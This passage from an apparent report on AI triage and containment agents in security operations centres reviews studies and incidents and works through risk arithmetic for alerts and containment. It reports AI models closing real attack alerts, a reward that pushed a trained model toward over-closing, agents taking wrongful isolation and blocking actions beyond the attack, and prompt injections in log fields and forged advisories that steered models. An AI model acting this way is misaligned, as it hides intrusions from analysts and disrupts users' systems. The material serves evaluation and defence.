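### Guardrails for advice

Because an analyst has little time for each answer, the most useful guardrail makes answers quick to check. Each factual claim should link to the log entry or lookup behind it. At the university, the tool's first version reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks, even though the text was accurate. The researchers then added screenshots of the source pages, which the language model could not have made up. Analysts used the tool on 105 more tickets over the next nine weeks and kept at least some of the screenshots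 in 90 per cent of those reports. This field test had six analysts and no control group, and it measured adoption rather than the number of errors caught.

Links to evidence also don't show what a copilot missed. The malware sample in the misread alert was real, and a genuine screenshot of its entry in a malware database would have made the wrong conclusion look stronger. To expose omissions, a copilot should also list which systems it searched, over what period, and which searches failed or returned nothing. In the pharmacy case, a line reading "server logs, last 24 hours" would have given the analyst something to question.

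Written explanations are a weaker safeguard than evidence. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Hahn and colleagues cite a SOC study in which analysts made little use of an AI tool that explained its output, and the tool did not make them more accurate. Liu and Gao review research outside security which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

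A copilot can also state how uncertain it is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tested ways of presenting a tool's confidence, but only in simulation. It proposes a follow-up with 40 people, 25 of them graduate-level students standing in for analysts. Stating uncertainty may not help if analysts remove it. On 26 of the university tickets, they deleted the tool's stated uncertainty before filing the report, so later readers saw a firmer conclusion than the tool had reached. A statement of what is missing, such as "no record of who created this task", gives the analyst a next step, while a general "uncertain" on every third alert is easy to ignore.

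Another option is to have the analyst record a provisional verdict before the copilot shows its own. In experiments in other fields, this reduced over-reliance, though Singh and colleagues warn that it can also lead people to reject good advice. It also takes time, so a busy centre might require it only for serious alerts and a random sample of the rest. The records would show how often analysts switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the copilot's verdict, and how often they do the reverse.

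Some practitioners would have a second model check the first. The evidence for this comes from tests on models without analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that a review within the same conversation can introduce new errors. Its system judges the first conclusion in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. This cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4 to 3.1 per cent on the same benchmark alerts. Liu and Gao found that checking each claim separately and showing which ones had failed raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. For another model they tested, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Telling a model to be sceptical of the notes did not reliably help.

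Training is the easiest guardrail for practitioners to recommend, but researchers have tested it least. Thurner and colleagues' participants suggested regular awareness training. The paper offers no evidence that it works, and Thurner and colleagues call for experiments comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure. Until then, SOCs could reasonably train people on mistakes the copilot has made in their own SOC and have everyone work some tickets by hand. The university's managers also withheld access until analysts had at least six months' experience, which gives newcomers time to learn the work first, but the study had no novice group for comparison.

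Limits on data access protect confidentiality but can make a copilot's answers worse. eSentire let analysts enter only public and non-sensitive internal data, and its agreement with OpenAI required deletion after 30 days and ruled out training on the queries. About half of Thurner and colleagues' participants blamed invented output on missing context, which strict limits can cause. One security chief reported that employees forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could use ChatGPT. A ban with no approved alternative may therefore push sensitive data somewhere less secure. The university avoided much of this conflict by running its model in-house, where it could search sensitive records without sending them out.

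These measures all assume that analysts will notice an error if given a fair chance. A centre can test this by planting errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a usable design in which 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group worked without AI, a second received the emails in the agent's order but saw none of its verdicts, and a third saw its verdicts and reasons. The researchers deliberately left wrong verdicts in the queue. They told the third group that the agent was right about 80 per cent of the time when it called an email malicious and 95 per cent of the time when it did not. They could then compare accuracy and time separately for the emails the agent got wrong.

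A SOC could do the same with old, solved cases in a training copy of its systems. Half the altered answers might contain an invented fact and the other half omit a decisive log entry, since a team that catches inventions may still miss omissions. Analysts should know that such tests happen, but not when. Small teams should interpret the results cautiously. If analysts catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be between about 53 and 89 per cent. Even so, a team that catches only three of ten omissions has learned that its copilot should keep a better record of its searches before more people use it.

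## Automated triage: what happens when AI closes alerts

With a copilot, an analyst can catch a wrong answer before closing the ticket. An agent that closes alerts itself removes that check, and vendors now sell this feature ready-made. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a workflow that classifies alerts and closes the false positives, while the customer chooses where a person must still approve the action.

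If such an agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses a few minutes and discovers the mistake. But if it closes an alert about a real intruder, the ticket leaves the queue, so nobody looks at it again. The intruder carries on, and the centre counts the alert as a false positive in its statistics.

A wrong closure can also affect later alerts. Some triage systems learn from past verdicts, so a closed attack becomes an example of harmless activity. Engineers also use false positives to decide which detection rules to narrow by adding exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how these exceptions pile up, points out that triage acts on the alerts a rule produces, while narrowing permanently changes the rule. An exception based on one wrong closure can therefore silence every later alert of the same kind.

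### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, and 20 of them come from real attacks, one alert per attack. An agent closes 90 per cent of the harmless alerts and 30 per cent of the real ones.

| | Harmless | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 9,980 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Closed by the agent | 8,982 | 6 | 8,988 |
| Left for analysts | 998 | 14 | 1,012 |

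The agent closes 6 of the 20 real attacks, a false-negative rate of 30 per cent. Even so, 8,982 of its 8,988 closures are correct, or 99.93 per cent, mostly because attacks are so rare. A program that closed every alert unread would be right 99.8 per cent of the time and miss all 20 attacks.

Spot checks don't easily reveal the problem. If analysts reinvestigate 200 randomly chosen closures each day, any one wrong closure has a chance of 1 − 200/8,988, or about 0.978, of escaping the sample. The chance that all six escape is roughly 0.978⁶, or 0.87. The check therefore has about a one in eight chance of including at least one of the missed attacks, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Analysts would have to check about 980 closures a day for an even chance of including one, and about 3,500 for a 95 per cent chance.

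Random checks are more useful for slowly measuring how often the agent misses attacks. Over 30 days, 200 checks a day would cover 6,000 closures and include about four missed attacks. The centre would then know it had a problem, but by then the agent would have closed 180 attacks.

Attacks can be much rarer than this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real SOC, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. One alert in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) came from a true attack, and another 27 per cent came from attempts that did not lead to a compromise. With true attacks that rare, the same daily check would include a wrongly closed one about once every 150 days.

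### Canale's test of model triage

In a recent experiment, one language model lost a share of detected attacks close to the 30 per cent in this example. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees, 343 managed devices and 35 log sources, which produce about 415,000 events a day. The company was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Canale planted attacks of 26 types and similar-looking harmless activity, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Because the simulator records which events belong to which attack, Canale could count every miss.

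Canale mainly compares detection methods by the share of attacks they find while raising no more than ten false positives a day, the most that analysts in the simulation can tolerate. Rules that match known bad patterns find 73 per cent of attacks but raise 4,640 false positives a day, and within the limit they find none. Fusion, a method that combines weak signals about the same person or machine into one alert and gives less weight to rules that fire often, does better.

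In the main triage test, fusion detected 39 of 73 attacks but still raised 32.7 false positives a day. Canale then gave each alert to a language model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. If the model labelled an alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert was closed.

| Who may close alerts | Attacks that reach analysts | False positives a day | Detected attacks erased |
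|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 of 73 | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 of 73 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 of 73 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with stricter limits | 28 of 73 | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives. They also erased 31 to 44 per cent of the detected attacks by closing every alert those attacks had raised. Counting erased attacks is fairer to the models than counting closed alerts, because an analyst may still see an attack if one of its alerts stays open. The stricter limits in the last row allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and fusion had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. These limits kept six of the 17 attacks from being erased.

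These closures happened because the models misjudged real events. Every event they cited was in the material, and a repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Links to log entries help an analyst check a copilot, but they would not have prevented these closures. Results were worse when attackers had written text into log fields they controlled, even though the models were instructed to treat those fields as untrusted data.

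Canale also trained a small model for the task, and the results show how a reward may teach a tool to close too many alerts. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer and training favours answers that score well. The model gained 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person scored 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so this reward favours closing an alert that has a 35 per cent chance of being an attack.

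The model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types missing from its training data before this step, and between 43 and 86 per cent after it, with an increase in all six training runs. Canale considers the reward a plausible but unproven cause. A fivefold penalty for closing attack alerts helped in one run but not in another.

### A fixed policy before the model

Canale recommends keeping the most dangerous alerts away from the model. Rare, severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts. Fusion handles the rest, using better-tuned rules and links between related people, devices and services, so that evidence about one raises the risk score of the others. A fixed policy then sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to analysts, bypassing the model. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and may close one only at a confidence of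 at least 0.9.

Canale ran this design on three simulated two-day periods, or "worlds", and then on three fresh ones generated after the design was final.

| | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Erased by the model | 0 | 4 |
| Reached analysts | 127 (61%) | 124 (57%) |
| False positives a day, before and after the model | 17.8 → 5.8 | 20.0 → 5.8 |

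On the first worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 answered. The other 25 depended on its verdicts, and all of them reached analysts too. But the model did not recognise every attack. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, and those attacks reached analysts only because each had another alert. Without the limits on confidence and risk, the model would have kept four attacks from reaching analysts.

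Zero losses out of 25 is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that erases one attack in ten would still show no losses in 25 attacks about 7 per cent of the time. The four losses on the fresh worlds confirm that the first result was partly luck.

Most of the gain came from better detection. On the one world where Canale compared the two designs, 37 per cent of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 followed the simpler fusion and 67 per cent when it worked in the full design, both with 3.3 false positives a day. The confidence limit works only if the model's stated confidence reflects its accuracy. When a small local model replaced Gemini 4, it erased 15 of the 25 attacks. The limit never stopped it because the model reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

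The design did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 attack types, then wrote ten more types. In the first three worlds, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the original types (88 per cent) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17 per cent). The other 67 attacks of the new types raised no alerts, so limiting which alerts the model may close could not have helped catch them.

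These figures come from a single author's simulation, which tested an architecture from their own earlier essay. The simulated company has unusually complete logs and about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real one would see. The 31 per cent for Gemini 4 is based on 39 detected attacks in one simulated world, so even within the simulation the plausible range is roughly 19 to 46 per cent. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection pipelines found the test intruders only once when limited to 100 false positives a day. The code and results are public. For a centre, the percentages are less useful than the finding that a model can remove nearly all the false alerts and a large share of the attacks at the same time.

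### Evidence that automated triage can work

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found similar losses with a different model and recorded logs from a public test network. It tested five common agent designs, all running the older GPT-4.1, which closed between 40 and 70 per cent of 225 attack alerts. One design treated a lack of results as a sign of safety, closing 98.6 per cent of alerts when its searches returned nothing, against 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned records. The five designs also made roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although only escalated alerts would be checked again.

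The improved system closes an alert only after it finds positive evidence of a harmless cause or completes a thorough search. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It closed only 3.1 per cent of attack alerts, and 99.3 per cent of its closures were correct. It sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, in a test set where 18 per cent were attacks. At about 11 cents an alert, triaging 10,000 alerts a day would cost around $1,100 a day.

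Even so, the low average mostly reflects two common kinds of attack alert, both from website scanning. Only five alerts came from other stages of the attack, and the system missed four of them, including one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a centre would care more about an intruder gaining administrator rights than about another website scan.

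Evidence from working SOCs is also encouraging, though harder to interpret. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. The system repeatedly rewrites a model's triage instructions and tests each version on 100 past alerts of one type. If no version catches every threat in that set, analysts continue to handle all alerts of that type. If one or more do, the system picks the one that closes the most harmless alerts.

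Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The system caught every threat for three of the four types, but only 81 per cent for the fourth, suspicious programs on computers. One of the three perfect results rested on just five threats. For alerts about stolen password hashes, the system avoided misses by closing fewer alerts, and the published figures imply that it closed a little under half of the harmless ones. The system was graded against the analysts' past decisions, so if an analyst had closed a real attack, closing it counted as correct.

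The same caution applies to the system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), which is designed for managed SOCs and learns from analysts' triage decisions. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage with several cooperating agents, describes AACT as one of several systems that reduce workloads with few false negatives. Such a system can apply a team's standards consistently, but it may also learn the team's blind spots.

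Vendors often report agreement with analysts instead. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that Stellar Cyber's product closed 8,047 alerts by itself during 124 days of customer trials and agreed with human analysts 99.7 per cent of the time. This rate doesn't show how many attacks the product caught. The agent in the worked example misses 30 per cent of attacks, yet a perfect analyst would agree with 99.93 per cent of its closures.

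The denominator for the 64 per cent figure is also unclear. The 8,047 closures were 64 per cent of the verdicts issued, which implies about 12,600 verdicts, but the trials covered 138,475 alerts. The company's announcement, in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), applies the 64 per cent to all the alerts. Stellar Cyber keeps a human review step, and its spokesperson Lisa Liu warned that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident".

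### The alerts that people never open

An automated tool should be compared with what analysts would have done without it, which includes leaving many alerts uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a Prophet Security survey of 250 security professionals, whose organisations left an average of 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated, with a median of 22 per cent. Respondents mainly blamed a lack of time or staff. Sixty per cent said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, for instance because it risked exposing customer data, and 34 per cent of all respondents said this had happened at least three times in a year.

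Other surveys report larger backlogs. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) describes a survey of 649 practitioners for the vendor Crogl, in which teams investigated only 37 per cent of daily alerts. These companies sell tools to clear the backlog, and their surveys measure different things. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the American retailer Target as a well-known example of the danger, because security products had raised alerts that were lost among the others.

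If a team skipped 28 per cent of the 10,000 alerts at random, it would leave five or six of the 20 attacks unopened, about as many as the agent closes. If it skipped 63 per cent, it would leave 12 or 13 unopened. In practice, teams usually open the most serious alerts first, which should reduce the number of attacks they miss, but they also misjudge some of the alerts they open. At ten minutes an alert, the team would need about 1,670 hours to triage all 10,000, but only about 170 hours for the 1,012 that the agent leaves for the team.

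An agent that wrongly closes some alerts about real attacks could still be an improvement for a centre with a large backlog, but not for one that already opens nearly every alert. Before switching the agent on, a centre should compare the attacks it misses now with those it would miss with the agent, allowing for any extra attacks that analysts would find in the time saved.

An unopened alert has one advantage over a wrongly closed one, because the centre knows that nobody has looked at it. If a second alert arrives about the same laptop, the first is still in the queue, whereas a closed ticket would give analysts a harmless explanation. A model's mistakes may also be more predictable than a tired team's omissions, because it may misjudge the same kind of attack every time. An attacker who gets past it once can then try the same method again.

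### Alerts the model may never close

Canale's policy protects 80 per cent of detected attacks from the model's mistakes. Suppose a centre provides similar protection by reserving for analysts certain classes of alert, which contain 16 of its 20 daily attacks and a tenth of its harmless alerts. The model can then close only the other four attacks. If it still wrongly closes 30 per cent of the attacks it handles, it misses about one a day instead of six. The analysts' queue grows from 1,012 alerts to about 1,900, which is still far below 10,000, but the result depends on how well the reserved classes separate attacks from harmless alerts.

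Severity labels alone are an imperfect way to choose these classes. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. On laptops, servers and other endpoints, the share was nearly 2 per cent. The company, which sells automated triage, estimates that this means about 50 real threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. Reserving only the more severe alerts would therefore cover most incidents but leave about one a week outside the reserved classes.

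A centre should therefore also reserve for analysts any alerts on the machines and accounts whose loss would do the most harm, such as the server that controls logins. It should do the same with alert types on which it hasn't tested the model, as Chen and colleagues' system does when no version passes testing. If a search returns nothing, the model shouldn't be able to close the alert unless other evidence shows a harmless cause. Nor should it be able to close an alert when the harmless explanation rests only on text an attacker could have written. Ordinary code has to enforce these limits outside the model, because a model that misreads an alert may also misapply an instruction about it.

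Disagreement between independent investigations is another useful reason to hold an alert. Of the 225 attack alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the best of the five standard designs missed 91, but only 26 were missed by all five. A centre that closed only the alerts all five agreed to close would also have sent analysts 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and would have had to run five investigations of each alert. It might use this check only for alert types where a missed attack would do serious harm.

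### Finding and reversing wrong closures

Analysts find more mistakes when they focus their checks on the closures most likely to be wrong. In the same benchmark, about 18 per cent of closures that followed only empty or failed searches were wrong, roughly twice the rate for other closures. Other warning signs are unusually low confidence and a recent change to the model or the detection rules.

Suppose four of the six missed attacks in the worked example are among the most doubtful tenth of closures. Checking 200 of those 899 closures gives nearly a two in three chance of including at least one missed attack, compared with one in eight for 200 drawn at random from all closures. Some checks should remain random, because a targeted sample can't reveal mistakes where nobody suspects them. As with a copilot, reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the agent's.

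Chen and colleagues retrain at once if these checks find a single missed threat. They retrain only on recent alerts rather than adding them to the old cases, since an address that was dangerous last year may now be blocked at the firewall.

Planting harmless simulated attacks gives a faster answer, because the centre knows in advance that these alerts should not be closed and doesn't have to search thousands of closures for an error. If an agent wrongly closes 30 per cent of attacks, ten planted ones have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one wrong closure. Passing the test is less conclusive, because an agent that closes none of the ten could still be missing a quarter of such attacks. Lowering that figure to 3 per cent would take about 100 planted attacks without a miss.

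Canale demonstrated a version of this as a nightly test of the detection methods. A simulator generates a fresh set of attacks, and the test fails if any main measure is more than three standard deviations worse than its usual value. A centre could run the same kind of test before every change to its rules or model, and count erased attacks as well as closed alerts. Some of the planted attacks must be of types not used for tuning, because Canale's system would have looked excellent if tested only on familiar attacks.

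Closures also need to be reversible. When a new alert involves the same user, machine or outside address as closed tickets from the past few days, the system should reopen those tickets and show them to an analyst together. This extends the protection in Canale's first worlds, where an attack was missed only if all of its alerts were closed. New intelligence about a malicious address should also trigger a search of both open and closed alerts. Reopening comes too late to stop an intruder who spreads within half an hour, but it can shorten an intrusion that would otherwise last for weeks.

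If a check or a planted attack exposes a wrong closure, the centre should return that type of alert to analysts and reopen similar alerts the agent has closed since the last successful test. It can find them only if each ticket records the rule that fired, the searches the agent made, its reason for closing the alert and the model version. Engineers should not use the reopened tickets to narrow a detection rule or train the next version of the agent until analysts have reviewed them.

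## Automated containment: the cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A centre that lets a tool isolate computers or disable accounts has to weigh, for each kind of action, the harm from a wrongful containment against the risk of waiting for an analyst. People usually notice a wrongful containment much sooner than a wrongly closed alert, but by then the containment has already done harm. Waiting is risky because many intruders reach a second machine within half an hour.

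### What a wrongful action breaks

Endpoint software isolates a computer by cutting every network connection except the one to the security platform. If the alert was false and the computer is a laptop, one person loses access to email and shared files. If it is a database server, every application that relies on it fails, including some that the centre may not know about. An analyst can release the machine in seconds if the endpoint software still responds, but interrupted transfers have to run again and applications may need restarting in a particular order.

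Checking whether an isolated machine is safe to release takes longer than releasing it. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) puts isolation at a few seconds and a system scan with configuration updates at around half an hour. These are examples for a planning model, not measurements, but a tool can clearly isolate a machine much faster than anyone can establish that it was harmless.

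Disabling an account blocks new logins, though on many systems someone must separately end the sessions already open. The owner loses every service that uses that login. The effect is wider when the account belongs to a program, such as a hospital booking system that uses it to reach a database. Disabling that account stops bookings for everyone. An administrator can switch an account back on in a minute, but the owner may need to set a new password and log in again on each device. If the tool has disabled the administrators' accounts, it may have locked out the only people who can reverse the mistake.

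Organisations usually block domains at a central filter, so one decision affects every computer. If criminals store malware on a popular file-sharing service, blocking the service's domain stops the malware but also cuts off everyone's legitimate files. Removing the block is quick, but some computers may cache the blocked response for a while, and customers whose emails bounced in the meantime may not write again.

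A tool can also isolate many devices or lock many accounts by repeating one misjudgement. Suppose a supplier releases a software update overnight and a tool mistakes the new updater for malware. It isolates each laptop as the update arrives, and by nine in the morning 400 are offline. Each ticket looks reasonable on its own. The help desk receives 400 calls, spare laptops run out after the first twenty, and nobody wants to reconnect all the laptops before someone finds the cause. An analyst could make the same mistake, but would probably have isolated only a few laptops before a colleague or a user's complaint interrupted.

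### The Microsoft Entra lockouts

In April 2025, an automated security process in Microsoft Entra ID, which manages logins to Microsoft 365 and other software, locked out legitimate users at many organisations. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by an administrator who could not sign in to Microsoft Teams on the morning of Saturday 19 April.

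The administrator's audit log shows that a component called MACE Credential Revocation, new to that organisation, appeared in its Entra system at 05:00:42 UTC. At 05:01 the component cancelled the tokens that kept the administrator's account logged in. Entra also listed the account as at risk because of "leaked credentials" and blocked it.

Microsoft's support staff later explained the cause to some customers. On 18 April the company had found login tokens for a small percentage of users in internal logs that should have held only metadata. It corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no sign of anyone misusing the tokens. It dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, a day later than the administrator's log, and Office 365 IT Pros could not explain the difference.

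In the administrator's organisation the error affected one account, while others reported several. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes mass lockouts across various organisations and notes that Microsoft gave users differing explanations. Nothing in Microsoft's statement suggests that a language model was involved. The case is still relevant to agents because the error came from a sensible precaution. Cancelling the tokens would only have made people log in again, but the false alerts marked their accounts as compromised.

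The lockout was also hard to recognise as a mistake. Microsoft's service status page showed no problem with Entra. The administrator suspected a false positive but reset the password anyway, which was the easiest way to unblock the account. Someone without access to self-service reset would have needed to find an administrator on a holiday weekend. The administrator considered leaked credentials a minor problem for accounts with strong multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. Waiting for a person to check those accounts would have carried little risk.

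### When to act without review

Whether acting at once is worth the risk depends on the probability p that the threat is real, the damage D an intruder does while the case waits for an analyst, and the harm C that a wrongful action causes.

If the tool acts at once, it causes a loss only when the threat is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the loss arises only when the threat is real, so the expected cost is pD. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pD, which rearranges to:

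p > C/(C + D)

If D is $40,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $10,000, the threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. The tool should therefore isolate the laptop whenever the probability of a real threat is above 0.2, even if the threat is probably false. If wrongly isolating a production server costs $500,000 and D is the same, the threshold is 500,000/540,000, or about 0.93.

D covers only the damage done during the wait. If a centre instead used the cost of an entire breach, say $5 million, the server's threshold would fall to 0.09, and a weak suspicion would justify an outage even if an analyst could have stopped the attack ten minutes later. The formula also leaves out the disruption from isolating a machine that is under attack, because it assumes the analyst would order the same isolation after the wait.

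The threshold therefore depends on how quickly someone can review the case. The next table assumes that damage builds up evenly at $40,000 an hour.

| Machine | Wait for review | C | D | Act alone if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 6 minutes | $10,000 | $4,000 | 0.71 |
| Laptop | 1 hour | $10,000 | $40,000 | 0.20 |
| Production server | 1 hour | $500,000 | $40,000 | 0.93 |
| Production server | 8 hours | $500,000 | $320,000 | 0.61 |

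A well-staffed centre has much less reason to let a tool isolate laptops on its own than a centre whose analyst is asleep, even if both use the same tool. Real damage rarely builds up evenly. An intruder may copy the most valuable files in the first few minutes, or wait for days and then encrypt everything at once. The figures for C are also guesses until a centre has asked the people who run its systems what an hour offline would cost.

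### If the reviewer is wrong

The formula assumes that the analyst always reaches the right answer after the wait. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognise about 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms.

This example uses the middle of each range and assumes that an attack the analyst dismisses does a further $400,000 of damage. The analyst misses 12.5 per cent of real attacks, which adds $50,000 to the average cost of waiting when the threat is real. The analyst also approves a quarter of the wrongful actions, so waiting prevents only three-quarters of their cost. The threshold becomes 0.75C/(0.75C + 90,000), which is about 0.81 for the server and 0.08 for the laptop. Waiting is less valuable when the reviewer makes mistakes, so the tool should act on weaker evidence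 than before.

If an analyst approves every request unread, the threshold falls to zero because waiting for approval delays the response without preventing any errors. The centre could then remove the approval step and respond faster with no loss of accuracy, but for a server whose outage would cost $500,000, it would do better to fix the review.

### If the probability is wrong

The second assumption is that p is a real probability, so about 95 in 100 cases that the tool scores at 0.95 should turn out to be attacks. If only 70 do, acting on the production server would cost 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 on average, while waiting would cost 0.7 × $40,000 = $28,000. The reported 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.93, but acting would cost $122,000 more than waiting on average.

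Canale measured this problem with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The two commercial models in the triage experiments scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than always answering 0.5. The risk scores from Canale's fusion method were no safer to use unadjusted, with one version scoring 0.24 and a better-tuned one 0.10.

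The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of AI advice for police officers in the first hour of a cyberattack, used different wordings to ask a DeepSeek model, yes or no, whether to shut down a system at once during a suspected ransomware infection. The model's answers were inconsistent. This was an illustration with a handful of answers, so it doesn't give an error rate. But if a model's answer depends on phrasing, its confidence in that answer can't reflect the evidence alone.

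A centre can estimate p from its own records instead. It collects past cases in which the tool reported a given score, has analysts investigate them independently and counts how many were real. This works for the laptop's threshold of 0.2, where a rough estimate is enough. It is much harder for the server, because telling 0.93 from 0.85 takes a few hundred cases, and few centres have seen that many suspected intrusions on production servers. The estimate also goes out of date when the model, the detection rules or the attackers' methods change.

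### If errors come in groups

The formula treats each decision as separate, but all 400 isolations in the faulty updater example rest on the same mistaken inference. Suppose the tool gives each laptop a 0.3 chance of infection, above the threshold of 0.2. If the errors were independent, about 120 laptops would be infected. With a shared cause, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 400 are infected and a 70 per cent chance that none is.

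If costs add up, the expected loss is the same either way. But taking 400 laptops offline at once may halt the business and cost far more than 400 times as much as taking one offline. Suppose the total is $20 million rather than $4 million, while the damage from waiting stays at 400 × $40,000 = $16 million. The threshold for the group is then 20/(20 + 16), or about 0.56, so the tool should not act at a probability of 0.3. The damage from waiting can also grow faster than the number of machines, for example when ransomware is spreading, which would lower the threshold.

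A tool that assesses one laptop at a time never makes this calculation. A limit on isolations per hour forces a person to make it once the count starts to rise. With a limit of ten, the faulty updater would cost about $100,000 in the first hour. In a real outbreak, however, the limit would leave most of the infected machines connected until someone raised it, so an analyst needs to be available to respond quickly.

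### Agents with containment tools

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) grades the containment actions an agent takes in a simulation, whereas most security benchmarks grade what a model writes. In each episode, an attacker moves through five stages, from a phishing email to an attempt to steal data. The defending agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains or reset accounts while the attacker keeps advancing. Every episode contains prompt injections. A fixed program compares each action with the correct answers.

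Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each and counted the episodes with at least one wrongful action. In the 3 February version of the paper, the share was 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90 to 97 per cent for the other three. Barnes's article *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) gives later, lower figures for the same models, from 45 to 82.5 per cent, and includes four additional models.

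| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful action | Wrongful actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 |
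| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 |

The article calls the third column a false-positive rate and describes the episodes it counts as ones the models should have left alone. That is misleading, because every episode contains a real attack. The models mostly acted against the right target and then against others too. GPT-5.2 made about 0.45 wrongful actions for each correct one, so roughly 31 per cent of its actions were wrongful, but 82.5 per cent of episodes included at least one. The benchmark doesn't test how often an agent acts when there is no attack, which would matter more in a SOC where most alerts are harmless.

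The models with the lowest rates in this table may have acted less often rather than more carefully. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and in all 15 the attacker reached the data-theft stage. It acted in the other 25, wrongfully in 18 of them (72 per cent). By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 Codex acted wrongfully in about 62 per cent of the episodes in which it acted.

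The errors were also systematic. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the second computer in the scenario and blocked harmless billing and personnel domains, apparently because such targets are often valuable to attackers. Its mistakes would therefore tend to affect the same departments each time. It took 62.5 per cent of its actions without first finding trusted evidence about the target.

Planted text also steered the models. Realistic fakes, such as forged security advisories, succeeded in 15 to 25 per cent of episodes with the original four models and in 45 per cent with Opus 4.6. Crude orders to ignore instructions rarely worked.

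Each model was tested on 40 episodes, so the true rate is plausibly about 31 to 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, which scored 45 per cent, and 68 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.2, which scored 82.5 per cent. The test conditions may also have made some models perform worse. According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), each reply was limited to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran without a separate reasoning phase. Barnes's scores stop in February 2026, and newer models have followed, including the Gemini 4 that Canale tested. Among the models Barnes scored, the newer Claude models took wrongful actions in more episodes than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a newer model is not necessarily more restrained. A centre would have to rerun the published test on the model it plans to use.

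### How scoring sets a threshold

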